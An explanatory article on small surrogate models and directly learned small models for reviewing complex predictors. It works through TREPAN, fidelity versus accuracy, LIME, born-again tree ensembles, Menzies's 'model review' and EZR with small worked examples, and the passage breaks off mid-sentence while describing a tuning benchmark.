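# Small surrogate models for inspecting and overseeing complex AI models

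## What is a surrogate model, and why would a reviewer want a small one?

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. People build surrogates because many models that now predict software defects, hospital deaths or loan defaults are too large to read. A neural network may combine its inputs through millions of adjustable numbers, and reading those numbers would not help a doctor or a bank examiner see why one case was rated riskier than another. A person can read and dispute a short list of rules that gives nearly the same answers. The idea goes back at least to 1995, when Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, a program that turns a trained neural network into a small set of yes/no questions.

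A reviewer here is anyone who has to judge a model without having built it, such as a regulator, a clinician or a colleague from another team. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) write that a clinician or regulator wants to know what a prediction model computes, where it is wrong, and whether the unexpected patterns in it are real. They add that a commercial model is often available only through an interface that returns predictions. That interface is enough to build a surrogate, because the reviewer can send in cases, record the predictions, and fit a simple model to the pairs. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, recommends surrogates for diagnosing models and exposing bias. In *Annexe 3*, the ICO also warns of a "seemingly unavoidable trade-off" between making the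 surrogate simple enough to understand and making it complex enough to represent the original.

### The models and what they learn from

The *target model* is the complex model that the reviewer wants to inspect. A *surrogate model* learns to imitate the target's outputs. A *directly learned small model* learns from data about the world instead of from a complex model's outputs.

A surrogate and a directly learned model can look identical. Both might be a tree of five questions about the same inputs, but they learned from different answers. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying decision trees, shows the difference in a few lines of code. A tree-learning program produces a directly learned model when it receives the true labels (the known outcomes, such as whether a file really had a bug). If it receives a neural network's predictions instead, the same program produces a surrogate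 for the network. Collecting true labels often takes time and money. Generating the network's predictions takes very little of either, so a surrogate can have as many training examples as its maker likes.

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, the philosopher Páez calls surrogates "models of models". A surrogate describes another model, whereas the simple and detailed models that physicists or economists use side by side both describe the same part of the world. For example, a surrogate for a hospital's risk model might contain a rule that lowers the predicted risk for smokers. That rule may describe the risk model very accurately even though it is terrible medical guidance, and a reviewer would want to know about it.

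The most common small surrogate is a decision tree, a set of if-then-else rules that a reader follows from the top. A tree for predicting software defects might first ask whether more than five people edited a file last month. If so, the next question might be whether the file is longer than 1,000 lines, and if it is, the tree predicts a defect. *Decision Trees*, from the manual for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, notes that deeper trees have more complex rules. The number of questions grows quickly with depth. A full tree four questions deep has 15 questions, the limit Craven and Shavlik set in their experiments, and one ten questions deep has 1,023.

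A surrogate need not be small. Páez mentions one that is itself a neural network, shallower than the original but no easier to read. In Liu and Yang's study, a large language model queried the target models and then wrote surrogates with a median of 128 terms. A surrogate of that length may suit a statistician who has a few hours to study it, but it is much too long for a card that a ward doctor could keep in a pocket.

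The tree above answers yes or no, but many models give a probability, and researchers often compare such models in *log-odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. UCLA OARC's teaching page *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression?* gives the example of a probability of 0.8, for which the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the log-odds are 1.386. An even chance has log-odds of zero. Because log-odds have no upper or lower limit, a simple model can add up the contributions of several inputs and the resulting probability will still be between 0% and 100%. Liu and Yang's surrogates differed from their targets by 0.126 log-odds on average, which, starting from an even chance, is the difference between 50% and about 53%.

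A *global surrogate* imitates the target across all its inputs. A *local surrogate* imitates it only for inputs near one case, such as a single loan applicant, and may be badly wrong elsewhere. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate can smooth away distinct regimes. For example, if the target treats two groups of cases quite differently, the surrogate may average the two treatments. Páez objects that local explanations are fragile, because a trivial change to the input or a second run of the same sampling procedure can produce a different explanation. He thinks a rough picture of the whole serves lay users better. A reviewer judging a whole system rather than one decision has a further reason to prefer a global surrogate, since each case needs its own local surrogate and there would be too many to read.

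### Fidelity is not accuracy

Craven and Shavlik measured their trees in two ways that are still standard. *Accuracy* is the percentage of test cases that a model classifies correctly. *Fidelity* is the percentage of test cases on which the surrogate gives the same classification as its target, whether or not that classification is correct.

Suppose a large network, the target model, judges whether each of 100 files from a software project contains a defect, and a small decision tree serves as its surrogate. The target is right on 90 files, and the surrogate agrees with it on 92. Of the 8 disagreements, 5 are on files the target got right and 3 are on files it got wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, the surrogate is right on those 3 files, so all 100 files can be sorted into a small table by whether each model was right.

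| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target right | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Target wrong | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The surrogate's fidelity is 92% (85 + 7) and its accuracy is 88% (85 + 3). Suppose the reviewer never sees the target and only checks the tree's answers against the truth. The tree reproduces 7 of the target's 10 errors, and the reviewer misses the other 3 because the tree gets those files right. The reviewer also finds 5 errors that the tree made but the target did not.

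At the same fidelity of 92%, the surrogate's accuracy depends on where its 8 disagreements with the target fall. If all 8 fell on files that the target got right, the surrogate's accuracy would be 82% and it would reproduce all of the target's errors. If all 8 fell on files that the target got wrong, its accuracy would be 98%, well above the target's own, and it would hide 8 of the target's 10 errors. The 98% version is the best for someone who wants to use the tree but the worst for someone who wants to find the target's faults, because the reviewer will not see the errors that the tree corrects.

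In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) also argues that evaluators must assess a surrogate's fidelity and accuracy separately, because it may faithfully reproduce its target's errors. For models that output probabilities, Burger measures disagreement as the average of (g(x) − f(x))² over a stated distribution of inputs, where f(x) is the target's probability for input x and g(x) is the surrogate's. Stating the distribution matters as much as the formula, because a surrogate that agrees with its target on last year's files may not agree on files in a new programming language.

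A single fidelity percentage can also mislead when one answer is rare. If the target predicts a defect in only 5 files of 100, a surrogate that always answers no has a fidelity of 95%, but the reviewer learns nothing from it. One remedy is to calculate fidelity separately for each class of answer. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists this among many ways of testing explanations.

The two measures can differ in practice. On one of Craven and Shavlik's four data sets, which concerns stretches of DNA called promoters, the extracted tree matched the truth on 87.6% of test cases but matched the network it was extracted from on only 85.7%.

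Results differ on whether a surrogate predicts better than a small model learned directly from the data. On Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease data, the network was right on 84.5% of cases, the surrogate tree on 81.8%, and a tree that a standard program learned directly from the data on 71.0%. The surrogates beat the directly learned trees on all four data sets, although the lead on the promoter data was not statistically significant. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found the reverse with medical insurance costs. Because these models predict an amount, they were scored by R², the share of the variation that a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect. A linear surrogate reproduced the neural network's outputs with an R² of 0.92. Against the real costs, the network scored 0.87, a linear model fitted directly to the data 0.78, and the surrogate 0.67. A surrogate can therefore imitate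 a good model closely and still predict less well than a model of the same size fitted directly to the data, though one data set and one kind of surrogate cannot show that this is usual.

### Menzies's proposal of "model review"

The most direct case for small models as an aid to reviewers comes from software engineering. In 2004, Tim Menzies helped start PROMISE, a meeting for research on software analytics, which uses project data to predict such things as which files contain defects or how long a job will take. By 2023 the meeting was shrinking, and Menzies thought too many of its papers still relied on data sets that were decades old. In *Model Review*, Menzies (2023) proposed that PROMISE put less effort into creating models and more into making them easy to review.

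Menzies notes that researchers have reported for years that very simple models perform exceptionally well on the usual tasks in software analytics, yet hardly anyone has asked whether the field could therefore be simpler and easier to understand. He also says that people assess complex models badly because such models overflow short-term memory. Reviewers then rely on cues, and one result is automation bias (the habit of following a machine's advice or its silence). He lists cases in which algorithms treated women, Black defendants or poor applicants unfairly, and he expects more because people tend to build their own advantages into what they make. He therefore argues that when one group creates a software system, another group must be able to criticise it and change it.

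Menzies claims this is practical because in many systems a few variables, which he calls "keys", control the rest. A reviewer would need to look at only those few variables to understand or correct such a system. If he is right, the ICO's trade-off matters much less, because a small model would leave out little of importance.

Menzies acknowledges limits to the proposal. Some data sets need several hundred examples, while others need a few dozen. He expects generative AI to change science dramatically, and argues for simpler methods only for classification, regression (predicting a quantity) and optimisation. He also does not think data mining alone can ensure fairness, so he asks for more varied design teams, long conversations with the people the software affects, and outside review of the riskiest projects.

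In *Explainable Software Analytics*, Dam, Tran and Ghose (2018) share the concern about reviewers, since a developer needs to know why a model flagged a file before she can fix it. But they state flatly that simple models sacrifice accuracy, and they call for research on how to manage the trade-off. Menzies calls this general view "more is more" and replies that its holders seldom test it. He asked a team that had reviewed 229 papers on large language models in software engineering how many had made a comparison with something simpler and non-neural, and the team listed 13. This is a fair criticism of the field's habits in 2023, but it doesn't show how the missing comparisons would have turned out.

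*Streamlining Software Reviews* (2024), a later paper from Menzies's group, describes a panel of experts who have limited time to find a good way of using some software and can label only a few examples. In *The Case for Compact AI*, a 2025 opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, Menzies says he often uses large language models for small jobs of his own. But for work that outsiders might criticise, he wants tools whose reasoning he can explain and his critics can audit.

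### Three claims in one

Most of the small models that Menzies has in mind are learned directly, although "model review" sounds like the inspection of a model that already exists. A defect predictor with two or three inputs, for example, has no network behind it and is meant as a replacement for a complex model. He also mentions summarising large models into smaller ones, and lists distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce what a larger one has learned, among the topics he would like to see at PROMISE. The proposal therefore mixes three claims that each need their own evidence: that a small model can do the task, that it shows what the complex model does, and that it helps a reviewer.

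High accuracy on new cases shows that a small model can do the task, but it reveals very little about a complex model that does the same job. Two models that are each right on 90 files out of 100 may make their errors on different files and so disagree on 20. They may also agree on every file but rely on different inputs. To learn what the complex model does, somebody has to measure the small model's fidelity by comparing it directly with the complex model, on inputs like those the reviewer cares about.

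Neither number measures how people use the model. A tree can be accurate, faithful and only seven questions long, and a reviewer may still misread it or trust it too much. Dam and colleagues caution that a model's size reflects its form and not its meaning, so counting branches is a poor substitute for watching people work with it. Páez, who favors small surrogates more than most, thinks that only user studies can settle how large a tree may grow before it stops being useful to a lay reader. In his own paper, Menzies strongly encourages experiments to find out whether people find the smaller models acceptable and useful, which was still largely unproven in 2023.

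## How is a small model made from a complex one, or in place of it?

The maker of a surrogate can use thousands of training examples, because a neural network answers each query in a fraction of a second. A small model trained directly on real-world data may have only a few dozen, because an expert or a long software test may need minutes or hours to label each one. The methods for making the two kinds of small model therefore differ a great deal, even when the resulting models look alike.

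### Imitation trades fidelity against size

Imitation takes four steps: choose inputs, query the target on them, fit a small model to the answers, and measure fidelity on fresh inputs. The inputs in the last step must be fresh because a large enough tree can memorise every answer used to fit it and still disagree with the target elsewhere. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the fitting step as a single formula. If f is the target and g is the surrogate, the maker looks for the g that minimises

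L(g, f) + λR(g)

Here L(g, f) measures how much the two models disagree, and R(g) measures the surrogate's size, for example the number of leaves in a tree (the end points, where it gives its answer). The number λ sets how heavily size is penalized, so a higher λ gives a smaller but less faithful surrogate.

As a toy example of this trade-off, suppose the target model approves a loan when 2i + s is at least 3, where i is the applicant's income and s is their savings. Each is a whole number from 0 to 3, so there are 16 possible applicants.

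| | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 0 | reject | reject | reject | approve |
| i = 1 | reject | approve | approve | approve |
| i = 2 | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| i = 3 | approve | approve | approve | approve |

A tree with two leaves can ask only one question. The best one is whether income is at least 1, and the resulting tree matches the target on 14 of the 16 applicants. It wrongly approves the applicant with i = 1 and s = 0, and wrongly rejects the one with i = 0 and s = 3. A third leaf, which approves applicants with no income if their savings are 3, raises the score to 15. To match all 16, a tree needs five leaves:

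```
Is income at least 2?
  yes: approve
  no:  Is income at least 1?
         yes: Is savings at least 1?   yes: approve   no: reject
         no:  Is savings at least 3?   yes: approve   no: reject
```

Four leaves are not enough. Each leaf of an ordinary tree covers a rectangle of the table. The approvals at (0, 3), (1, 1) and (2, 0) need three separate leaves, because any rectangle that holds two of them also holds a rejection. The rejections at (0, 2) and (1, 0) need two more, because any rectangle that holds both also holds an approval.

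If L is the share of the 16 applicants on which the models disagree and R is the number of leaves, the five-leaf tree is best when λ is below 1/32, the three-leaf tree when λ is between 1/32 and 1/16, and the two-leaf tree when λ is between 1/16 and 1/8. A four-leaf tree is never best, because the fourth leaf alone corrects nothing. The formula doesn't determine which λ is right, but the choice matters because a reviewer who saw only the two-leaf tree would conclude that the target ignores savings. The two-leaf tree's fidelity of 87.5% also assumes that all 16 kinds of applicant are equally common. If half of the real applicants had an income of 1 and no savings, its fidelity would be at most 50%.

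The size of a faithful surrogate also depends on the kind of model. A *rule set* approves a case if at least one of its rules applies. Three rules match the loan model exactly: approve if income is at least 2, if income and savings are both at least 1, or if savings are at least 3. Vidal and Ferry describe programs that choose such rules from a large pool. The programs minimize a penalty for each positive case that no rule covers and each rule that wrongly covers a negative case, while keeping the total length of the rules under a fixed limit. They produce a surrogate when given the target's answers instead of true labels. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the programs generate promising rules as they go instead of listing them all.

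### How TREPAN works

TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's 1995 program, had most of the parts that later extraction programs use. It needs the trained network and its training data, but it doesn't use the network's internal numbers.

TREPAN first replaces the label of every training example with the network's own answer. It then grows a tree from the top, one question at a time. In an ordinary tree-learning program, each question divides the examples among the branches, so the lower questions are based on very few of them. TREPAN can generate more examples where they are needed. To choose a question for applicants with an income below 2 and savings of at least 1, for instance, it creates new applicants who meet both conditions, sends them to the network, and adds the answers to its data. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question.

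TREPAN invents a case by drawing each input separately from the values that input takes in the training data. Each value is therefore realistic, but the combination may not be. For example, drawing sex and pregnancy independently will sometimes produce a pregnant man, and the tree may then use some of its questions to imitate the network's answers about patients who do not exist.

TREPAN also chooses where to grow next. For each unfinished branch n it calculates

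reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the branch, and fidelity(n) is the tree's estimated agreement with the network on those cases. A branch that receives 40% of cases with a fidelity of 90% scores 0.04. A branch that receives 10% of cases with a fidelity of 70% scores 0.03, so TREPAN would extend the first branch even though the tree is worse on the second. This rule makes good use of a small tree, but it puts off rare cases, and a reviewer may care about those most.

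TREPAN's trees can use more complicated questions than ordinary trees. TREPAN first finds the best simple question, then tries adding conditions to form an "m-of-n" question, which is whether at least m of n conditions hold. One such question is enough for the loan model, namely whether at least two of these four conditions hold: income at least 1, income at least 2, savings at least 1, and savings at least 3. A tree with that single question has two leaves and matches the model on all 16 applicants, but TREPAN might not find it because it adds conditions one at a time. The tree looks much smaller than the five-leaf one, but both contain four conditions.

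Craven and Shavlik counted conditions as well as questions. They used these counts as a stand-in for how easy the trees were to understand, which they found hard to measure directly. On data about which stretches of DNA code for proteins, TREPAN's trees had an average of 10 questions and 36 conditions, while trees from a standard program that learned from the true labels had 155 of each.

With the settings in the paper, TREPAN stops extending a branch once its queries show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the cases there get the same answer from the network. It also stops when the tree reaches its limit of 15 questions. Across the four data sets, the trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. The networks were tiny by later standards, with no more than 40 hidden units, so these figures are weak evidence about larger ones.

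### Better queries, and how many to make

Later programs invented better inputs. The method in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) first fits a set of overlapping clusters to the training data. Features vary independently within a cluster, but the clusters differ, so old age and many prescriptions, for example, can occur together. To choose a question deep in the tree, the program draws new cases from these clusters, restricted to the values that lead to that point.

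An older approach draws cases from the whole population and discards those that do not reach the branch. This wastes many draws at deep branches. If every question halves the cases, only one in 32 reaches a branch five questions down, so the program needs 32,000 draws to get 1,000 useful ones. Bastani and colleagues found that drawing cases directly at the branch gave higher fidelity at every tree size they tried. They also compared their program with CART, a standard tree learner that generates no new inputs, on 12 further target models. Their program had higher fidelity on all 12, but the margin varied a lot. On one medical data set it scored 0.900 to CART's 0.818 (on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed positives and false alarms), and on another it scored 0.970 to CART's 0.967.

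The same experiments are a reason not to read much into any particular question in a tree. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) and counted how many questions matched between pairs of trees. With 2,000 samples, 52% matched. With 20,000 samples, 67% did, so a third of the questions still changed from one run to the next. Under the older approach, only 25% matched even with 20,000 samples. Bastani and colleagues proved that as the number of samples grows, their tree converges to the one the same procedure would build from unlimited data, but that tree may still be too small to follow the target closely.

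How many queries would guarantee a given fidelity? Suppose a tree disagrees with the target on more than a share ε of inputs. The chance that m random queries all miss the disagreement is less than (1 − ε)^m. If the program could have produced any of H different trees, the chance that some bad tree passes all m queries is less than H(1 − ε)^m. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to make

m ≥ (1/ε) ln(H/δ)

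queries. With a million possible trees, 337 queries are enough to be 95% sure that a tree which matched every answer has a fidelity of at least 95%.

In practice a small tree seldom matches every answer. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, therefore extended the argument to trees that get a few queries wrong, which requires more queries. They tested the approach on four language models that filled in "he" or "she" in sentences about a person's birth period, location and occupation. In the extracted trees, occupation mattered most, and the most common rule was that a nurse is female.

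Ozaki and colleagues calculated that they needed between 124 and 546 queries to reach 80% fidelity with 90% confidence, depending on the size of the tree and the number of errors allowed. But their template can produce only 360 different sentences, so a reviewer could have tested every one and measured the fidelity exactly. Their theorem also assumes that some tree of the permitted kind matches the target perfectly, which is unlikely for a small tree. Testing the surrogate on fresh inputs doesn't require this assumption. If a surrogate agrees with its target on 900 of 1,000 random inputs that weren't used to fit it, its fidelity on inputs of that kind is 90%, give or take about two percentage points.

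### LIME and other local surrogates

All the surrogates described so far are global. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, makes local ones. Vidal and Ferry class these local surrogates as linear, meaning each is a weighted sum of the inputs.

LIME makes many altered copies of the case and queries the target on each of them. It gives every copy z a weight w(z), which is large for copies close to the original and small for distant ones. Then it fits a simple linear model g by minimising the weighted error

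Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

while keeping the number of inputs in g small. The user sees a short list of inputs, each with a number for how strongly it pushed the prediction up or down.

The target approves the loan applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 1. Changing each value by at most one step gives nine applicants, including the original. If all nine have the same weight, and approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the best linear fit gives income a coefficient of 1/2 and savings a coefficient of 1/6. Near this applicant, income appears to matter three times as much as savings, although the target's formula gives it only twice the weight. For an applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 3, the target approves every neighbour, so both coefficients are zero. These coefficients correctly describe the neighbourhood, since no small change would alter the decision, but they don't show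 how the target decides.

The result also depends on how far the altered copies are from the original and how quickly their weights decrease with distance, and the person running LIME has to choose both. A neighbourhood that covered the whole grid would give a different pair of coefficients for the same applicant.

### Turning a forest into one tree without any loss

Some complex models can be imitated perfectly. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) shows how to replace a random forest with a single decision tree that gives the same answer on every possible input. The method finds the smallest such tree, measured by depth or number of leaves.

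The method works because a forest, unlike a neural network, changes its answer only at the thresholds that appear in its trees. If the trees compare income only with 1, 2 and 3, the forest treats all incomes between 1 and 2 alike. Together, the thresholds for all the inputs divide the possible cases into boxes, and the forest gives the same answer for every case in a box. The loan table is an example with 16 boxes.

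The program then works out the best tree for every rectangular block of boxes, and combines the results for small blocks into results for larger ones. If the forest gives the same answer throughout a block, the block needs no questions and its depth is 0. Otherwise the program tries each way of cutting the block in two and keeps the cut that minimises

1 + max(depth of left part, depth of right part)

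It stores each result because the same block appears in many different cuts. For the loan table, the answer is a depth of 3, because a tree two questions deep cannot hold five leaves.

The method is difficult because the number of blocks grows quickly. Each input with k thresholds multiplies the number by (k + 1)(k + 2)/2. The loan table has two inputs with three thresholds each, which makes 10 × 10 = 100 blocks. Eight inputs with nine thresholds each would make about 84 trillion. The program can skip most blocks by proving that they can't improve the result, but Vidal and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows. Even checking whether a given tree matches a given forest everywhere is NP-hard.

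In the experiments, the running time rose exponentially with the number of inputs and much more slowly with the number of trees in the forest. All the forests in the main experiments were small, with ten trees of at most eight leaves each. Finding the exact tree with the fewest leaves took 23 minutes on average for a breast cancer data set with nine inputs, and less than 20 seconds for each of the other five data sets. A faster version of the program does not search for the smallest tree but still guarantees a perfect match. On the breast cancer data, it took about one second and produced trees with 48% more leaves than the smallest possible.

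The exact trees were often too large to read. The table shows the average number of leaves for four of the six data sets, and for all six together.

| Data set | Whole forest | Exact tree, least depth | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
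| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Average of all six | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 |

For breast cancer, a forest with 61 leaves in total became a single tree with at least 890. The single tree is larger because it has to represent separately the many combinations that ten voting trees can express compactly. Many of those combinations never occur in the data, and some are impossible, so the pruning step in the last column removes every question that has no training examples on one side.

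The pruned trees are small enough to read, but they are no longer guaranteed to match the forest on new cases. They still match it on all the training examples, because pruning never changes the leaf that a training example reaches. Vidal and colleagues report that pruning barely changed average accuracy, which fell from 80.4% to 80.3%. They do not report how often the pruned trees agreed with the forests on new cases, which a reviewer of the forest would need to know.

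Some methods compromise between matching a target everywhere and matching it on a sample. Vidal and Ferry describe a method that removes trees from a forest while preserving all of its answers. It solves for a smaller forest, searches for an input on which the two forests give different answers, adds that input as a constraint, and repeats until it finds no such input. Newer versions require the answers to match only on plausible inputs, so they can remove more trees. For neural networks, Vidal and colleagues consider a perfect match unattainable in most cases, so surrogates for these networks remain approximations, which tend to get worse as the target becomes more complex.

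### Learning directly by splitting the data in two

The direct methods from Menzies's group start from a table in which the inputs are quick to list but the outcomes are slow to obtain. A team can list thousands of video encoder configurations in seconds, but it has to run the encoder to find out how well each one performs. *Can AI be Easy?* (Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly, 2026) mentions an exhaustive test of 11 encoder settings that took more than 1,000 hours. Expert judgement is slow too, and *Streamlining Software Reviews*, the 2024 paper on expert panels, puts careful labelling at 10 to 20 examples an hour.

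In his "model review" paper, Menzies gives a procedure called recursive bi-clustering that needs very few labels. It begins with any row of the table and finds the row farthest from it, A. Then it finds the row farthest from A, which is B. The distances depend only on the inputs, so nobody has had to label anything yet. The procedure next places every other row X along the line from A to B, at the position

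x = (a² + c² − b²) / (2c)

where a is the distance from X to A, b is the distance from X to B, and c is the distance from A to B.

The formula follows from the Pythagorean theorem. A perpendicular of height h from X meets the line at a distance x from A, so a² = x² + h² and b² = (c − x)² + h². Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a² − b² = 2cx − c², which rearranges to the formula. If a = 6, b = 8 and c = 10, for example, x is 3.6, so X is somewhat closer to A's end. The procedure splits the rows at the median value of x and repeats the process within each half.

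The procedure needs labels only to decide which half of the data to keep. In the greedy version, somebody evaluates just A and B, and the procedure discards the half nearer to the worse one. Each round uses two labels and halves the table, so 10,000 rows need about 26 labels (2 × log₂(10,000)).

To make the result readable, Menzies compares a project's current cluster with its desired cluster. The program divides each input into ranges and scores each range by y²/(y + z), where y is how often the range occurs in the desired cluster and z is how often it occurs in the current one. A range that occurs in 80% of the desired rows and 20% of the current ones scores 0.64. One that occurs in 10% of the desired rows and none of the current ones scores only 0.1, because it is distinctive but too rare to be much use. The program then builds short rules from combinations of the ten or so best ranges.

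*Streamlining Software Reviews* acknowledges that discarding half the data based on two labels can eliminate good examples early. SNEAK, a later program from the group, builds the whole tree of clusters before it discards anything. It then looks for a division that covers many rows, gives a lot of information about the inputs, and is easy to explain to a person in a short question.

### The EZR loop

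EZR, the toolkit in *Can AI be Easy?*, drops the clusters and sorts the labelled rows into good ones and the rest. A row may have several goals, such as high throughput and low delay. EZR rescales each goal to run from 0 to 1 and combines them into one number, the row's distance from an imaginary row that is perfect on every goal. Lower is better. Menzies and colleagues give the following loop, with its default settings:

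1. Label four rows at random. Put the best two in a group called "best" and the other two in a group called "rest".
2. For up to 128 unlabelled rows, compare the distance to the centre of "best" with the distance to the centre of "rest". Pick the row that looks most like "best" and least like "rest".
3. Label that row and add it to "best". If "best" now holds more than about √N of the N rows labelled so far, move its worst row to "rest".
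4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 50 times.
5. Grow a small decision tree from the labelled rows.

By the end there are at most 54 labelled rows, about seven of them in "best". Updating the two groups takes almost no time because the program only adjusts a few running averages when a row moves, whereas many competing programs rebuild a whole set of trees after every new label. Step 2 is also simpler than usual because it chooses the row that looks best, while other programs often start by labelling the rows with the most uncertain predictions. Menzies and colleagues tried such strategies for two years and found none that worked better.

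The tree in step 5 predicts a row's distance from perfection. At each point the program picks the question that leaves the rows on each side most alike. If a question sends n₁ rows one way and n₂ the other, and the outcomes on the two sides have spreads s₁ and s₂, the program minimises

(n₁s₁ + n₂s₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

The spread is the standard deviation for numbers and the entropy (a measure of how mixed a set is) for categories. For a numerical input, EZR considers only a cut at the median, and it stops splitting when it can no longer make two groups of at least three rows.

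EZR's median rule can miss an obvious cut. In an example from the paper, ten people have ages from 0 to 200. The seven aged 40 or under are alive, and the three aged 80 or over are dead. A cut between 40 and 80 would separate them perfectly, but the median rule cuts at 21. This leaves one living person among the dead, in a group of four that is too small to divide again. Menzies and colleagues tried finer cuts and found that the median tended to work best on their data. That is plausible with only 54 rows, where a finely placed cut may reflect only chance.

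To use the tree, a team ranks new rows by their predicted distance, labels the top five, and keeps the best of those. On the group's own collection of software problems, this method usually gets most of the way to the best row known with fewer than 100 labels.

### A directly learned tree does not explain another model

The EZR loop never uses an existing complex model. If a company already configures its servers with a neural network, an EZR tree might recommend better settings than the network does, but it would not show the engineers which settings the network tends to select or when the network fails.

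Menzies and colleagues see an advantage in not having a second model. They argue that readers of a surrogate can't easily tell where it departs from its target, whereas readers of an EZR tree see the actual decision boundary. This is true if the tree makes the decisions. If the network makes them, the tree's boundary may differ from the network's.

EZR could produce a surrogate if its labels came from a complex model, and one example in the paper comes close. Its data came from running COCOMO, a long-established set of formulas for estimating the cost of software projects, on 10,000 imaginary projects. But EZR would be an odd choice for inspecting a model. Nearly all the rows it labels are ones that look good, so its tree is based on very little information about how the model treats the rest. The paper's tests also measure how good the recommended rows are, and a tree can do well on that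 measure without matching the model's predictions for most projects.

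## How well do very small models perform in software analytics?

Software analytics uses project data to predict outcomes, such as which files contain defects or how many person-months of effort a project will need. It also covers configuration tuning, the search for settings that make a program fast, cheap or reliable. Settings can greatly affect performance. In a table Menzies and colleagues use to illustrate EZR, a data-processing system has a throughput of 23,075 and a latency of 159 under one group of settings, and a throughput of 310 and a latency of 9,421 under another. *How Low Can You Go?* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2025) mentions a database with 460 on/off options, which has 2⁴⁶⁰ possible configurations, far too many to try.

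A defect predictor has to be right about most files, but a tuning tool only has to find one good configuration and can be wrong about nearly all the others. Much of the older evidence for small models is about prediction, while the larger and newer studies are about tuning.

### The evidence for key variables

Menzies, Peng and Lustosa (2021), in *Fairer Software Made Easier (using "Keys")*, argue that software reaches very few of its possible states, so a few variables, called keys, control the rest. A system with N variables of S values each has S^N possible states, but the program's logic rules most of them out. Programmers also reuse the same structures and keep returning to the same small part of the code. In one of the paper's examples, a medical system for monitoring anaesthesia patients, one of the 525,312 observed states occurred more than half of the time, and 49 accounted for 91%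 of the probability.

Menzies and colleagues estimate the number of keys from the number of common states. Since k on/off variables can distinguish at most 2^k states, telling 49 states apart takes at least six variables (log₂(49) ≈ 5.6). But a reviewer would need 48 variables if each of 48 unusual states differed from the normal one in only one variable, and that variable was different for each state.

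The same calculation gives nine keys each for two classifiers, one that finds security flaws in Mozilla code and one that labels defects on GitHub. Both are support vector machines, which judge a new case by comparing it with stored examples. They had kept 271 and 300 examples, so a few hundred were enough. But the comparison normally uses every input variable, so these counts are very weak evidence of how many variables matter. The 2021 paper does not establish whether all data sets have keys.

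Studies that discard inputs and then check accuracy give more direct evidence. Menzies lists several, most of them from his own group. Two or three attributes were enough to predict defects, and four to eight to predict effort. Across 11 data sets on how long GitHub issues stay open, the median number of attributes needed was three. In models of requirements for NASA space missions, researchers could ignore two-thirds of the decisions and still find good designs.

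Other studies discarded examples instead. In 2008, defect models that learned from 50 randomly chosen examples did no worse than models that learned from thousands. In a 2023 study of 250 GitHub projects, which averaged 6,000 commits (recorded changes to the code) each, defect models built from the first 150 commits were as good as those built from much larger samples.

These results support the claim that a small model can do the task, but there are two reasons to interpret them cautiously. First, inputs often overlap. Long files tend to have more branches, authors and edits, so a model may need only one of these measurements even if all of them affect defects. A different set of three inputs might work equally well, and a reviewer who saw only one set could wrongly conclude that the other inputs don't matter. Second, a small model may match a large one because the recorded measurements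 contain little information about defects, which would limit both to the same mediocre accuracy.

### Simple methods against deep learning

Researchers compare simple methods with neural networks less often than one would expect, and only some of the published comparisons come from outside Menzies's group. In Communications of the ACM, Menzies cites work at University College London on estimating the effort of programming tasks from their written descriptions. He reports that a support vector machine using weighted word counts was more accurate than deep learning and about 100 times faster.

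This is evidence that a neural network isn't needed, but not that a model small enough for a person to read would be enough. A classifier based on word counts may have a separate weight for each of thousands of words. Ganguly and Menzies cite a survey of machine learning on tabular data in which tree-based methods such as random forests and XGBoost still outperform neural networks on medium-sized tables. The same limit applies to that finding, because these methods combine many trees, often hundreds, which is too many for a person to read in practice.

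Menzies and colleagues also compared a 30-line text filter with FASTREAD, an earlier tool that helps researchers find relevant papers for a literature review. On three of four collections, the filter needed about 100 labels to find at least as large a share of the relevant papers as FASTREAD had found with roughly 300 to 630. On the fourth, the filter levelled off at 82%, while FASTREAD reached 95%. The filter also had considerable help, because each run began with 20 papers already known to be relevant, and one collection contained only 48 relevant papers.

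### A test on 127 tuning tasks

The broadest test of small-data methods in this field is Ganguly and Menzies's study of 127 tasks. Each task is a table whose rows are options, and looking up one row's outcomes counts as one label. The tables have 3 to 1,044 inputs and 82 to 166,975 rows. The tasks are less varied than the total suggests, since 35 of them are about forecasting the health of open-source projects and have five inputs each. Another 21 have little to do with software engineering, covering topics such as wine quality and hospital readmissions.

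The score measures how far a method moves from an average row towards the best row in the table:

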